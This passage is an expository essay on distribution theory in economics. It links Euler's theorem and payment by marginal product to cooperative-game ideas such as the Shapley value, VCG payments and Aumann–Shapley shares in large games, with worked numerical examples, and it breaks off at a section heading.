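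Constant returns at every size create a further problem, which Hicks took from the economist Piero Sraffa. If price equals unit cost at every scale, a firm has no reason to prefer one size to another, so nothing determines how an industry's output divides among its firms. Samuelson did not think this mattered much, since demand still fixes the industry's total output. To avoid the problem, Hicks had to assume that "technical diseconomies" eventually make a growing firm less productive. He admitted some doubt about whether so abstract a theory could still include whatever limits the size of real firms. It is hard to see why a firm that really doubles everything it uses should become less efficient, so if its efficiency falls, some input has probably not doubled.

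### A hidden fixed factor

Return to the workshop with output $(LK)^{1/3} = 6$, where marginal payments leave 2 units over. Suppose that there is a third input $T$, of which the workshop has exactly one unit, and that output is really

$$F(L, K, T) = (LKT)^{1/3}.$$

With $T = 1$ this gives the same output as before, but $F$ has degree one. The marginal product of $T$ is 2, so the three inputs receive 2 each and nothing remains. The same thing can be done to any production function. Define

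$$F(x, T) = T f(x/T).$$

Multiplying $x$ and $T$ by the same number multiplies $F$ by that number, and $F(x, 1) = f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $T$ at $T = 1$ gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial T} = f(x) - \sum_i x_i f_i(x),$$

so the new input's marginal product is always exactly the amount that the other payments leave.

Lionel McKenzie used this construction in general form in a 1959 paper on whether a competitive economy has an equilibrium. In the rival model of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, firms can earn pure profits, which go to their owners. McKenzie's firms all have constant returns and earn no profit, so he treats that income as payment for entrepreneurial resources. In the workshop, labour and capital get 2 units each under both models, and the last 2 units are a dividend in Arrow and Debreu's model and payment for an input in McKenzie's.

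Samuelson thought this kind of reasoning was empty. Like Wicksteed's truism about the physical product, it is consistent with the result of any conceivable experiment, because one can always blame a scarce input. He gave the example of a sphere, whose volume is not proportional to its radius, and one could explain this too by inventing another scarce factor. The result would be odd. The volume has degree three in the radius, so by the formula above the radius would receive three times the volume and the invented factor minus twice the volume. Samuelson accepted that a firm's residual must be due to something, but thought one could call it whatever one liked, for example a rent on institutional advantage.

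His criticism is decisive when the only evidence for $T$ is the residual itself. The workshop's accounts fit the production function $(LK)^{1/3}\,T^{1/2}$ equally well, because it also gives 6 when $T = 1$. The marginal product of $T$ would then be 3, and payments would total 7. The only reason to give $T$ an exponent of 1/3 is that it makes total payments equal output.

If $T$ is something one can identify and vary, however, such as a site with a stream or one manager's attention, the hypothesis can be tested. Without a hidden input, splitting the workshop into eight raises total output from 6 to 12. If output is $(LKT)^{1/3}$ and each part gets an eighth of $T$, each makes 0.75 and the total stays at 6. One could also rent another site and see whether output rises at the predicted rate. If it does, the 2 units are a rent in the same sense as the landlord's share in Wicksteed's farm, and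 competition for the site would push its price to that level. Most real cases lie between these two. Management is plainly an input, but it is hard to say what would count as twice as much of it.

### Increasing returns and monopoly

Adding a fixed factor does not solve the problem when the elasticity of scale is above one. For the workshop that makes 36 units and owes 48, the construction gives $F = (LK)^{2/3}\,T^{-1/3}$, and the share of $T$ is $-12$. The accounts balance only if the supplier of $T$ pays 12 units to supply an input that reduces output.

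The entry of new firms doesn't solve the problem either. If returns keep increasing, unit cost has no minimum for competition to push firms toward. Wicksell saw that the same problem arises when there is a minimum, but at a size so large that the market has room for only a few firms. Suppose each firm in an industry has the production function $x^2/(1+x^2)$, and the industry has only 1.5 units of input. A single firm would make about 0.69, of which marginal payments would take 0.43. Two equal firms would together make 0.72, which is less than the 0.92 needed for marginal payments.

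Wicksell expected such industries to end in monopoly or a cartel. The large firm keeps its position only because it came first. A rival on the same scale would ruin both of them, and small firms survive only in remote places. The large firm's owners therefore keep a profit that competition can't remove. Wicksell believed that better transport was spreading this pattern, though it had not yet spread to agriculture.

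A firm with power over its price doesn't pay marginal products in full. It hires each input until the input's price equals marginal revenue, $MR$, times the marginal product. Its total payments are therefore $MR \times e(x) f(x)$, and as a fraction of its revenue, $p f(x)$, they come to

$$e(x) \times \frac{MR}{p}.$$

Wicksteed's monopolist had constant returns and a marginal revenue of half the price, so half the revenue went to the inputs. In the workshop with increasing returns, $e$ is 4/3. If marginal revenue is three-quarters of the price, the inputs receive all the revenue, and labour and capital each get the value of 18 units. Averaging their marginal products along the path from zero to the actual amounts would give the same figures. If marginal revenue is half the price, labour and capital each get the value of 12 units, and the owner keeps the value of the remaining 12.

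Samuelson's general equation describes the case where the fraction is one. New firms take customers from existing ones until revenue just covers cost, even though each firm still has some control over its price. The payments then use up the revenue, but they are not Euler shares, because labour and capital each receive 18 when their marginal products would entitle them to 24. Gerald Shove, reviewing Hicks's book in 1933, called workers exploited when they earn less than the value of their marginal product, and Flatau relates this to Joan Robinson's *Economics of Imperfect Competition*, published the same year. By this definition, workers can be exploited even when firms make no profit. As Wicksell noted, the ratio between the two payments is still the same as it would be if each input received its full marginal product.

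Even where every firm is small and operates at minimum cost, there may be increasing returns in the economy as a whole. Hicks distinguished between the private and social marginal products of labour. The private product is what another worker adds to one firm's output while everything else stays the same, and the social product is what another worker adds to total output once all of industry has adjusted. The social product is generally higher because a larger economy allows firms and industries to specialise more narrowly. Wicksell expected a similar gain if two similar countries removed the tariffs between them. If 1 per cent more of every input raised national output by 1.1 per cent, paying all inputs their social marginal products would take 110 per cent of that output. Competitive firms avoid this deficit by paying the private marginal product, which is less than an extra worker adds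 to the economy. Hicks guessed that the difference was not very great.

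## What changes when the components are people rather than divisible inputs?

Hicks's extra worker is small compared with a firm and even smaller compared with the economy. In a group of a few people, each person is a large part of the group and can only join or leave entirely. Suppose that three workers supply the workshop's 27 units of labour, 9 each, and that a fourth person owns the 8 units of capital. If each unit of labour is paid its marginal product of 4/9, each worker earns 4. If one worker leaves, output falls from 18 to about 13.74. This loss of 4.26 exceeds the worker's pay because labour's marginal product rises as labour becomes scarcer. If the owner of the capital leaves, output falls to zero.

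These losses, about 4.26 for each worker and 18 for the owner, are the four people's removal contributions. They sum to 30.8, but there are only 18 units to divide.

Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, distinguish the margin of a commodity, which is one more tiny unit, from the margin of an individual, which is the whole person with everything they supply and demand. The two can differ greatly. In their example, a firm is the only possible producer of some good, has constant returns to scale and charges a price equal to its marginal cost. It makes no profit, so nothing is due to it at the commodity margin. But its customers might have lost a great deal if it had never existed, and Makowski and Ostroy offer Edwin Land and the Polaroid camera as an illustration.

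### Why whole contributions rarely add up

Cooperative games show the problem without any production function. Let two people obtain $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ on their own and $v(12)$ together. Their removal contributions are $v(12) - v(2)$ and $v(12) - v(1)$, and the sum is

$$v(12) + \left[v(12) - v(1) - v(2)\right].$$

The bracket is the gain from cooperating. If the two people can make 3 and 2 alone and 9 together, the gain is 4 and their contributions are 7 and 6. The contributions sum to 13, which exceeds the total by 4 because each includes the whole gain. Ostroy and Song conclude that in a two-person game the contributions sum to the total only when there is nothing to gain from cooperating. When everyone is essential, the excess grows with the number of people. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, give the case where the full group obtains 1 and every smaller group obtains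 nothing. Each person's contribution is then 1, so with ten people the contributions sum to 10.

With three or more people, the sum of the contributions can also fall short of the total. In the three-person majority game, any two people obtain 1, all three also obtain 1, and one person alone obtains nothing. When anyone leaves the group of three, the remaining two still obtain 1, so every removal contribution is 0. Paying each person their contribution would therefore leave the whole total undivided.

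### The Shapley value

The amount a person adds to the total depends on who is already there. In the majority game, a person adds 1 when joining one other person but nothing when joining a pair. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging the amount each person adds over every order in which the participants could arrive one at a time, with all orders equally likely. This average is the person's Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth" to a coalition formed at random.

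With $n$ participants forming the set $N$, the formula is

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of people in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. They can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, the people after $i$ in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders, and there are $n!$ orders in all.

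In the majority game, participant 1 adds something only when exactly one other person is already in the coalition. There are two such coalitions, each with weight $1! \times 1!/3! = 1/6$, and participant 1 adds 1 to each, so participant 1's Shapley value is 1/3. The same holds for the other two participants, and the three values sum to 1.

The averaged credits add up to $v(N)$ in every game. In any single order, the credits are the successive increases from zero to $v(N)$, so they sum to $v(N)$, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. This requires neither constant returns nor smoothness.

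Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the axioms that single out the value:

- Efficiency: the payoffs sum to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two participants who add the same amount to every coalition of the others receive the same payoff.
- Null player: a participant who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each participant's payoff in the combined game is the sum of their payoffs in the two.

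Efficiency and symmetry are enough to settle the majority game, but an uneven game requires the other two axioms as well. Shapley's paper has a market in which some people own one left glove, others own one right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. In one such market, $L$ owns a left glove, and $A$ and $B$ each own a right glove. If we add a game in which all three people are needed to obtain a dollar, every group can obtain the same amount as in the sum of two other games, one that needs just $L$ and $A$ and one that needs just $L$ and $B$. In each of these simple games, the axioms give the people needed equal shares of the dollar and anyone else nothing. So $L$ must receive $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and $A$ and $B$ $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$ each. Any game breaks up into simple ones in this way, which is why only one rule satisfies all four axioms.

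Additivity is the axiom people find hardest to accept, because it links games that may be unrelated. Neyman weakened this objection by showing that the axioms determine a game's value even if they hold only for the games built by adding and subtracting its subgames.

Shapley compared his value with wages in a game between a landlord, who owns a cornfield, and peasants, who own only their labour. Suppose there are four peasants, and one, two, three or four of them can grow a crop of 10, 16, 19 or 20. The landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second, third, fourth or fifth, and on arrival he adds whatever the peasants already present can grow. His value is $(0 + 10 + 16 + 19 + 20)/5 = 13$, which leaves 1.75 for each peasant. A wage equal to what the last peasant adds would be only 1. If returns increase instead, with crops of 1, 4, 12 and 20, the last peasant adds 8, and paying all four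 peasants that wage would take 32, more than the entire crop. The Shapley value divides the 20 exactly, giving the landlord 7.4 and each peasant 3.15. As Shapley remarks, the wage may be higher or lower than the value, depending on the shape of the production curve.

### A redefined marginal product

If a person's marginal product is their removal contribution, which is what the full group would lose without them, then payments equal to marginal products don't add up to the total in nearly every game. Ostroy and Song read the Shapley value as a way around this that redefines a person's marginal product as a weighted average of what they would add to each coalition they could join. With this definition, the payments add up to the total.

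The weight printed in their paper mistakenly has a plus one where the correct weight, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$, has a minus one. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) gives the correct version. In the majority game, the printed weight comes to 1 instead of 1/6, so each person would receive 2 out of a prize of 1.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, had already found a version of this idea that leaves the definition of a contribution alone and changes the function instead. They looked for a function $P$, which they called the potential, whose removal contributions add up to $v$ in every game, including the smaller games that remain when people leave. Start with $P = 0$ for the empty group. The requirement

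$$\sum_{i \in N} \left[P(N) - P(N \setminus \{i\})\right] = v(N)$$

then determines $P$ for one person, then for two, and so on, so there is only one such function. In the majority game, $P$ is 0 for one person, 1/2 for a pair and 5/6 for all three. Each person's removal contribution to $P$ is $5/6 - 1/2 = 1/3$, the Shapley value, and Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the two agree in every game. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) writes the potential out directly as a weighted sum of the worths of all the coalitions, with the weight $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!/n!$ on $v(S)$.

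Wicksteed justified payment by marginal product with the threat of withdrawal, but this argument doesn't carry over to the Shapley value. If one member of the majority game leaves, the other two lose nothing, yet that member's Shapley value is 1/3. In the two-person game, either person could destroy the whole gain by leaving, but each receives only half of it. The case for the Shapley value therefore has to rest on its axioms or on the fairness of a random order. Shapley values also add up to the total whatever the numbers in the game are, so the adding-up is not informative in the way it is under Euler's theorem, where it depends on how output scales with the inputs.

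### Games with many copies of each person

Ostroy and Song's other approach keeps the ordinary idea of a contribution and makes the people small. They treat each participant as a type, of which there can be any amount, and write $F(x)$ for the most that a population $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ can obtain by sorting itself into coalitions:

$$F(x) = \max \sum_S \alpha_S\, v(S) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{S \ni i} \alpha_S = x_i \text{ for each } i.$$

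Here $\alpha_S \ge 0$ is the number of times coalition $S$ forms, which may be a fraction. Doubling the number of people of every type lets each coalition form twice as often, so $F$ is homogeneous of degree one. It is also concave, meaning that a population halfway between two others obtains at least the average of their totals.

Under this treatment, the three people in the majority game can obtain more than the 1 they obtain together. If each pair forms half of the time, everybody is fully occupied and the total is $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$. With two copies of each person, six people make three whole pairs and obtain 3. This is reasonable if each pair produces something, but not if two votes out of three decide who gets a single budget. Ostroy and Song trace such cases to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's definition of a coalition's worth as what it can secure against the opposition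 of everyone else. They instead give larger coalitions a kind of property right, so that outsiders can't interfere with what the members do among themselves. They aim for a game in which $F(1, \dots, 1) = v(N)$, so that splitting people's time between coalitions gains nothing.

A homogeneous concave function is superadditive: $F(x + y) \ge F(x) + F(y)$, so two populations obtain at least as much together as apart. Concavity gives $F\left(\tfrac{x+y}{2}\right) \ge \tfrac12 F(x) + \tfrac12 F(y)$. By homogeneity, the left side equals $\tfrac12 F(x+y)$, and doubling both sides gives the result. Ostroy and Song reverse the inequality in their proposition and call $F$ subadditive, which would mean that people lose by cooperating. Their later results use the correct direction.

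Constant returns to population is a strong assumption. Ostroy and Song acknowledge that it contradicts the principle that the size of the market limits the division of labour. Hicks and Wicksell expected increasing returns for whole economies because of that principle.

Now replace each participant with $k$ identical copies. One person is then a fraction $1/k$ of their type, and homogeneity turns the effect of removing that person into a ratio of the kind that defines a derivative:

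$$F(k, \dots, k) - F(k, \dots, k-1, \dots, k) = \frac{F(1, \dots, 1) - F(1, \dots, 1 - \tfrac1k, \dots, 1)}{1/k}.$$

As $k$ grows, the right-hand side approaches the rate at which the total falls when a little of one type disappears. If $F$ has a gradient, this rate is the partial derivative. The Euler gap is the sum of these contributions, one for each type, minus $F(1, \dots, 1)$, the total for one person of each type.

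The gap can't be negative. The tangent plane of a smooth homogeneous function passes through the origin, and a concave function never rises above its tangent plane. When a whole person leaves, the plane falls by exactly that person's Euler share, so the total falls by at least that much. Since the Euler shares sum to the total, the whole contributions must sum to at least the total.

Take two types and let

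$$F(x_1, x_2) = \sqrt{x_1 x_2}.$$

If $x$ people of one type and $y$ of another together obtain $\sqrt{xy}$, then one person of each type together obtain 1, and either alone obtains nothing. The partial derivatives at $(1,1)$ are both 1/2. With $k$ people of each type, the total is $k$. Losing one person reduces it to $\sqrt{k(k-1)}$, so each person's contribution is $k - \sqrt{k(k-1)}$.

| People of each type | One person's contribution | Sum for one of each type | Euler gap | Shortfall for the whole population |
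|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 1.003 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

The gap is roughly $1/(4k)$. It shrinks as $k$ grows because each person becomes easier to do without. When one of ten people of one type leaves, the other nine can work with the ten of the other type almost as well. The last column is the gap multiplied by $k$, which is the extra output needed to give everyone their full contribution. This amount levels off at about a quarter of one pair's output, so it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the population's total output.

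The square root is smoother than any function Ostroy and Song's formula gives for a finite game. For two people who obtain 1 together but nothing alone, the formula gives $\min(x_1, x_2)$, because a surplus person of either type has nobody to work with. This function has a kink where $x_1 = x_2$, and its gap stays at 1 for every $k$.

The gap can also be zero from the beginning. In the market with one left glove and two right gloves, removing $L$ reduces the total by a dollar and removing either $A$ or $B$ leaves it unchanged, so the contributions sum to the dollar available. Here $F$ has a gradient, and the Euler shares are 1, 0 and 0. Ostroy and Song state that the Shapley value coincides with the Euler shares whenever $F$ has a gradient, but in this market it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The two get closer as the market grows. In Shapley's table of values, the owner of a right glove receives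 0.167 when there are two right gloves and one left, and 0.099 when there are eight right and four left. Shapley thought that the larger side deserved some credit for its bargaining power. Its members could agree to keep a few gloves off the market, which might raise the price of the rest.

### Full contributions and honest reports

So far the total has been common knowledge. Usually a group has to ask its members how much they value the possible outcomes, and people may lie if it helps them. Ostroy and Song show that someone who receives all of what they contribute can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

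Suppose the group chooses the outcome with the largest total reported value. Let $W$ be the total gain and $W_{-i}$ the most that the others could obtain without person $i$. If $i$ receives their full contribution, their payoff is the true total from the chosen outcome minus $W_{-i}$. Their report can affect the choice of outcome but not $W_{-i}$, and an honest report already leads to the outcome with the largest total. A lie either leaves the total unchanged or reduces it, and the liar bears the whole loss.

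*Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) gives an example in which Erik can write a paper at a cost of 4. The paper is worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William, so writing it creates a gain of 1. It would not be written if any one of the three were missing, so each contributes the full gain of 1. For each to receive that amount, Paul must pay 2, William must pay 1, and Erik must receive 5 before his cost. Paul's payment is the cost minus William's value, so it doesn't depend on what Paul says. If he claims a value of 2.5, he still pays 2. If he claims 1.5, the paper isn't written and he loses his gain of 1.

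If a rule instead divides the gain of 1 equally, Paul pays $2\tfrac23$ and is better off by a third. If he understates his value as 2.1, the gain appears to be only 0.1. He then pays about 2.07 for a paper worth 3 to him and comes out 0.93 ahead.

The payments of 2, 1 and 5 are Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists who found versions of them independently between 1961 and 1973. Economists designed these schemes for situations where markets work badly, such as public goods and monopoly. Makowski and Ostroy found that the schemes work because they reward each person with their marginal product, taking the whole person as the unit. They summarize earlier theorems as showing that every scheme that chooses the best outcome and gives people no reason to lie must do the same, apart from a lump sum that each person pays or receives.

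Erik receives 5 but his readers pay only 3, so someone outside the group has to supply the other 2. Delacrétaz and colleagues show that in general this deficit equals the sum of the buyers' contributions. The producer's contribution is the whole gain $W$, because there is no gain without a producer, so adding that contribution and subtracting $W$ leaves the deficit unchanged. The VCG deficit is therefore the Euler gap for one copy of each participant, here $3 - 1 = 2$.

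Lump-sum charges can sometimes cover the deficit, but they are hard to set because a person's charge must not depend on that person's own report. A charge of 2/3 each would raise the missing 2 and leave each of the three with 1/3. If the paper were worth only 2.1 to Paul, each contribution would be 0.1, and with the same charges all three would do better to stay out.

The deficit can also be understood through what Delacrétaz and colleagues call Lindahl prices, which can differ from person to person and at which everyone, including the producer, wants the best outcome. Paul will pay at most 3 and William at most 2, and Erik needs at least 4 in all. Many pairs of prices satisfy these conditions. Paul would like to pay 2 and have William pay 2, William would like to pay 1 and have Paul pay 3, and Erik would like to collect 3 from Paul and 2 from William. The payments don't balance because each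 person's VCG payment comes from their own favourite prices. They balance only if just one list of Lindahl prices is possible for the chosen outcome.

The shortfall also depends on whose honesty is in doubt. If everyone knows Erik's cost, he needs only 4, but his readers' payments still total only 3. With private goods, the payments can cover the cost. Suppose Erik sells separate copies of a book. The first copy costs him 1 and the second costs him 2, and a copy is worth 3 to Paul and 4 to William. Each buyer's VCG payment is 2, the cost of the last copy, so Erik receives 4, which is more than his total cost of 3.

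If nobody outside the group supplies money, the payoffs can't exceed the total, so a positive Euler gap means that at least one person receives less than they contribute. Ostroy and Song show that such a person can gain by misreporting. But the gap also limits that gain, because the liar can't end up with more than their full contribution as long as the others receive at least what they could obtain without the liar. Paul got 0.93 by lying, just under his contribution of 1. In the square-root example with ten people of each type, someone who receives the Euler share of 0.5 can gain at most 0.013 by lying, and with a hundred of each type at most 0.0013.

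## Why do many small participants receive exactly their Euler shares?

With a hundred people of each type in the square-root game, each person contributes 0.501, which is almost the Euler share of 0.5. The difference disappears if the people become infinitely numerous and infinitely small while the total amount of each type stays the same. Game theorists call a game with such participants non-atomic. Robert Aumann, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Lloyd Shapley worked out the theory in a series of memoranda for the RAND Corporation that began in 1968. They wanted to model competitive situations with so many people that no one person has any noticeable influence.

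Suppose there are $n$ types of participant, in amounts $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A coalition can contain any amount $s_i$ from 0 to $x_i$ of each type $i$, and can obtain $f(s)$ on its own, with $f(0) = 0$. In *Vector Measure Games*, Milchtaich (1998) calls a game like this, where a coalition's worth depends only on how much of each type it contains, a vector measure game. In the workshop, the 27 units of labour now belong to countless workers and the 8 units of capital to countless owners, and a coalition with $L$ units of labour and $K$ units of capital makes $L^{2/3}K^{1/3}$.

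### Averaging over all scales

The Shapley value averages over random orders of arrival, which can be produced by letting everyone draw a random arrival time between 0 and 1. By time $t$, roughly a fraction $t$ of each type has arrived. Out of a thousand people of one type, about 500 are present at time ½, typically give or take 16. Out of a million, about 500,000 are present, give or take 500. With a continuum of participants the proportions are exact, so those who arrive before any given participant form a copy of the whole population at scale $t$. *Values and Derivatives* calls such a group a "perfect sample". As Mertens (1988) explains, the participant's own arrival time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so every scale counts equally.

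A newcomer of type $i$ who arrives at time $t$ therefore adds to the total at the rate $f_i(tx)$. The average over all arrival times is the value of one unit of type $i$, and the whole type receives

$$x_i \int_0^1 f_i(tx)\,dt.$$

This is the Aumann–Shapley share. Its formula is called the diagonal formula because the points $tx$ lie on the diagonal of the box that contains all possible coalitions. In *Values of games with a continuum of players*, Kannai (1966) obtained a value of this kind by treating the continuum as a limit of finite games. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, Aumann and Shapley (1968) instead derived an explicit formula from axioms like those for finite games.

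The shares add up to $f(x)$ whatever the returns to scale, as they do with the finite Shapley value. By the chain rule, $\sum_i x_i f_i(tx)$ is the rate at which $f(tx)$ rises with $t$, so integrating it from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives $f(x)$.

The formula is also a good approximation to the Shapley value in large finite games. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) gives a theorem for functions with continuous partial derivatives. If every participant is small enough, the gap between each one's Shapley value and the formula is an arbitrarily small fraction of that participant's size. The workshop's function doesn't meet this condition, because its slopes become infinite as one input runs out, but it is covered by a weaker condition from Aumann and Shapley for continuous functions that never decrease.

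For a function of degree one, the partial derivatives are the same at every scale, so the average of $f_i(tx)$ is $f_i(x)$. The Aumann–Shapley share therefore equals the Euler share, $x_i f_i(x)$. In the workshop, labour receives 12 and capital 6.

For degree $k$, the partial derivatives satisfy $f_i(tx) = t^{k-1} f_i(x)$, and since

$$\int_0^1 t^{k-1}\,dt = \frac{1}{k},$$

each Aumann–Shapley share is the Euler share divided by $k$. The Euler shares sum to $k f(x)$, so division by $k$ is exactly what they need. In the workshop with degree 4/3, Euler shares of 24 each become 18 each, and in the one with degree 2/3, shares of 2 each become 3 each.

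Many functions have no degree, and then no single divisor will do. Let the components be units of two products, and let the cost of making $q_1$ of one and $q_2$ of the other be

$$C = q_1 + q_1 q_2.$$

At $(2, 3)$ the cost is 8. The partial derivatives $1 + q_2$ and $q_1$ are 4 and 2, so the Euler shares are $2 \times 4 = 8$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, which add up to 14 and exceed the cost by 6. Along the path $(2t, 3t)$, the partial derivatives are $1 + 3t$ and $2t$, which average 2.5 and 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The Aumann–Shapley shares are therefore $2 \times 2.5 = 5$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$, which add up to 8.

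The shares of 5 and 3 are sums over the two terms of the cost. The term $q_1$ has degree one and contributes 2, all of it due to the first product. The term $q_1 q_2$ has degree two and contributes 6, so its Euler shares of 6 and 6 are halved to 3 and 3. The first product's share is therefore $2 + 3 = 5$, and the second's is 3.

### What happens if one side is not small

The argument about perfect samples works only if every participant is small. Suppose one person owns all 8 units of the workshop's capital while the workers remain a continuum. When the owner arrives at time $t$, $27t$ units of labour are already waiting. They can make nothing without capital and $18t^{2/3}$ with it, so the owner adds $18t^{2/3}$. The average of this over $t$ is 10.8, which is much more than the owner's Euler share of 6. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

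| Who acts as a single participant | Labour's share | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 6 |
| All owners of capital | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| All workers | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| All workers, and all owners of capital | 9 | 9 |

The technology is the same in every row, but the group that a newcomer is likely to join differs. A single owner is often the first to supply any capital, whereas one of countless small owners nearly always joins a group that already has capital and labour in the usual proportions.

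Small alliances have little effect on what their members receive. If a tenth of the owners act together, their joint share is about 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 they would receive separately. Wooders and Zame (1987), in *Large Games*, prove that in a broad class of large finite games, a small syndicate receives nearly the sum of what its members would receive by acting alone.

### Divisions that no coalition can improve on

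A group of participants might still refuse these shares if it could do better by itself. The core is the set of divisions of the total under which no group could do better by itself. Aumann and Shapley (1970) prove in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* that the core of a game contains exactly one division, the Aumann–Shapley value, if the game is superadditive, homogeneous of degree one and smooth in a certain technical sense. For functions of degree one, this value gives each participant its Euler share.

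There is a short proof when $f$ is concave, as the workshop's function is. Since a concave function never rises above its tangent plane, every coalition $s$ satisfies

$$f(s) \le f(x) + \sum_i f_i(x)(s_i - x_i).$$

Euler's theorem says that $f(x) = \sum_i x_i f_i(x)$, so two of the terms on the right cancel and leave

$$f(s) \le \sum_i s_i f_i(x).$$

The left side is what the coalition can make alone, and the right side is what it receives when each unit earns its marginal product, so no coalition gains by leaving.

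In the workshop, a group with 8 units of labour and 1 of capital can make $8^{2/3} = 4$ on its own. At 4/9 per unit of labour and 3/4 per unit of capital, it receives $3.56 + 0.75 = 4.31$. It has too much labour for its capital, so it does better inside the larger group. A group with 2.7 units of labour and 0.8 of capital can make 1.8 on its own and also receives 1.8. It has the same ratio of labour to capital as the workshop as a whole, so it neither gains nor loses by leaving.

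These balanced groups are why only one division is stable. Suppose that each unit of type $i$ receives $p_i$, that the payments use up the total, and that no coalition can do better alone. Then the difference between what a coalition receives and what it can make, $\sum_i p_i s_i - f(s)$, is never negative. For a scaled-down copy of the population, $s = tx$, the difference is zero, because both terms equal $t f(x)$, so it is at its minimum there. Since such a coalition could have slightly more or less of any type, the derivative of the difference with respect to each $s_i$ must be zero. Therefore $p_i = f_i(tx)$, which equals $f_i(x)$.

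Paying members of the same type differently doesn't help. If some workers receive more than others, the worse-paid half of the workers can combine with half of the owners, the worse-paid half if owners' pay also differs. Together they can produce half the total, but they receive less than half of it.

This is one answer to why labour should get 12 rather than 9. If labour and capital each receive 9, a unit of labour earns 1/3 and a unit of capital 9/8. All the workers and half of the owners then receive $9 + 4.5 = 13.5$, but they could make $27^{2/3} \times 4^{1/3} \approx 14.29$ on their own. They would gain by leaving out the other owners, who receive 4.5 but add only about 3.71 to output. If one person owned all the labour and another all the capital, no such group could form, and an equal split would be stable.

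Aumann and Shapley's own proof adds a thin slice of any coalition, with the same proportions as the coalition, to a scaled-down copy of the population, rather than using a tangent plane. By superadditivity, the total rises by at least what the slice could make alone. The slice's payment at marginal rates equals this rise, so the slice receives at least what it could make alone. By homogeneity, a slice containing one thousandth of the coalition can make one thousandth of what the coalition can, so the whole coalition also receives at least what it could make alone.

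Superadditivity is essential here. Euler's example $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ has degree one, but Aumann and Shapley point out that it isn't superadditive. At $(3, 4)$ the total is 5 and the Euler shares are 1.8 and 3.2. If these are payoffs, the two types would reject them, because they can make 3 and 4 on their own. If the function gives costs instead, each type pays less than it would alone, and the theorem applies because the negative of the function is superadditive.

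Without superadditivity, the value can also give a group less than it could make alone. Neyman notes that two games have the same value if they agree on all coalitions that are nearly perfect samples of the population, so the value does not depend on what unbalanced groups could make. If workers with no capital could make 15 units by hand, the diagonal formula would still give them 12, and they would all leave. Superadditivity rules this case out because the population would make more divided than together. Moving one unit of labour out of the workshop would reduce the workshop's output by about 0.45 units, but that labour could make 0.56 units by hand.

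### How much proportional scaling does stability require?

When the workshop's output is $(LK)^{1/3} = 6$, no division is stable. Half of the workers and half of the owners can make $54^{1/3} \approx 3.78$ on their own, but however the 6 units are divided, at least one such group receives no more than 3. The two halves together could make 7.56, so the population has no reason to stay in one workshop.

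When output is $(LK)^{2/3} = 36$, smaller groups are less productive. The Aumann–Shapley shares of 18 and 18 are stable, but so is every other division that gives labour between 12 and 24 and pays all members of a type equally. With increasing returns, the threat to leave is too weak to determine the shares.

Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1999), in *The core of a class of non-atomic games*, find exactly how much scaling is necessary when the function is concave. Apart from a mild continuity condition, the core is non-empty if and only if

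$$f(tx) = t f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Only copies of the whole population have to scale in proportion. Other coalitions needn't. Their example, for up to one unit each of two types, is

$$f(x, y) = \sqrt{xy}\,\left(1 - \varepsilon (x - y)^2\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a positive number below one ten-millionth. When $x = y$ the bracket is 1 and the function scales in proportion, but doubling a lopsided coalition doesn't quite double what it makes. With one unit of each type, the only stable division is still ½ each. Full homogeneity matters if one asks more of the game. Einy and colleagues show that every coalition, considered as a separate population, has a non-empty core only if the function has degree one everywhere.

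For smooth concave functions, one can check the condition at a single point instead of at every scale from zero up. The core is non-empty exactly when the Euler shares at the actual amounts add up to the total, and in that case the Euler shares are its only member. As the population grows from nothing, the total traces a concave curve from the origin. If the shares add up, the tangent to this curve at full size passes through the origin, so it coincides with the straight line from the origin to the curve's end point. A concave curve can't rise above its tangent or fall below that line, so the curve must be straight. Wicksteed's short proof assumed proportional scaling only around the current size, which for a concave function guarantees it at all smaller sizes.

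Concavity is sufficient for stability when the shares add up, but it isn't necessary. Einy and colleagues also consider a population of size 1 with only one type, where a coalition of size $x$ makes $3x^2$ for $x$ up to $\tfrac12$ and $-x^2 + 4x - 1$ for larger $x$. At full size the total is 2 and its slope is 2, so the Euler share is the entire total. Half the population can make only 0.75, less than the 1 it receives. Output per head is highest at full size, as it was for Hicks's firms at minimum unit cost. The only stable division gives everyone output at the rate of 2.

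### What the result says about competition

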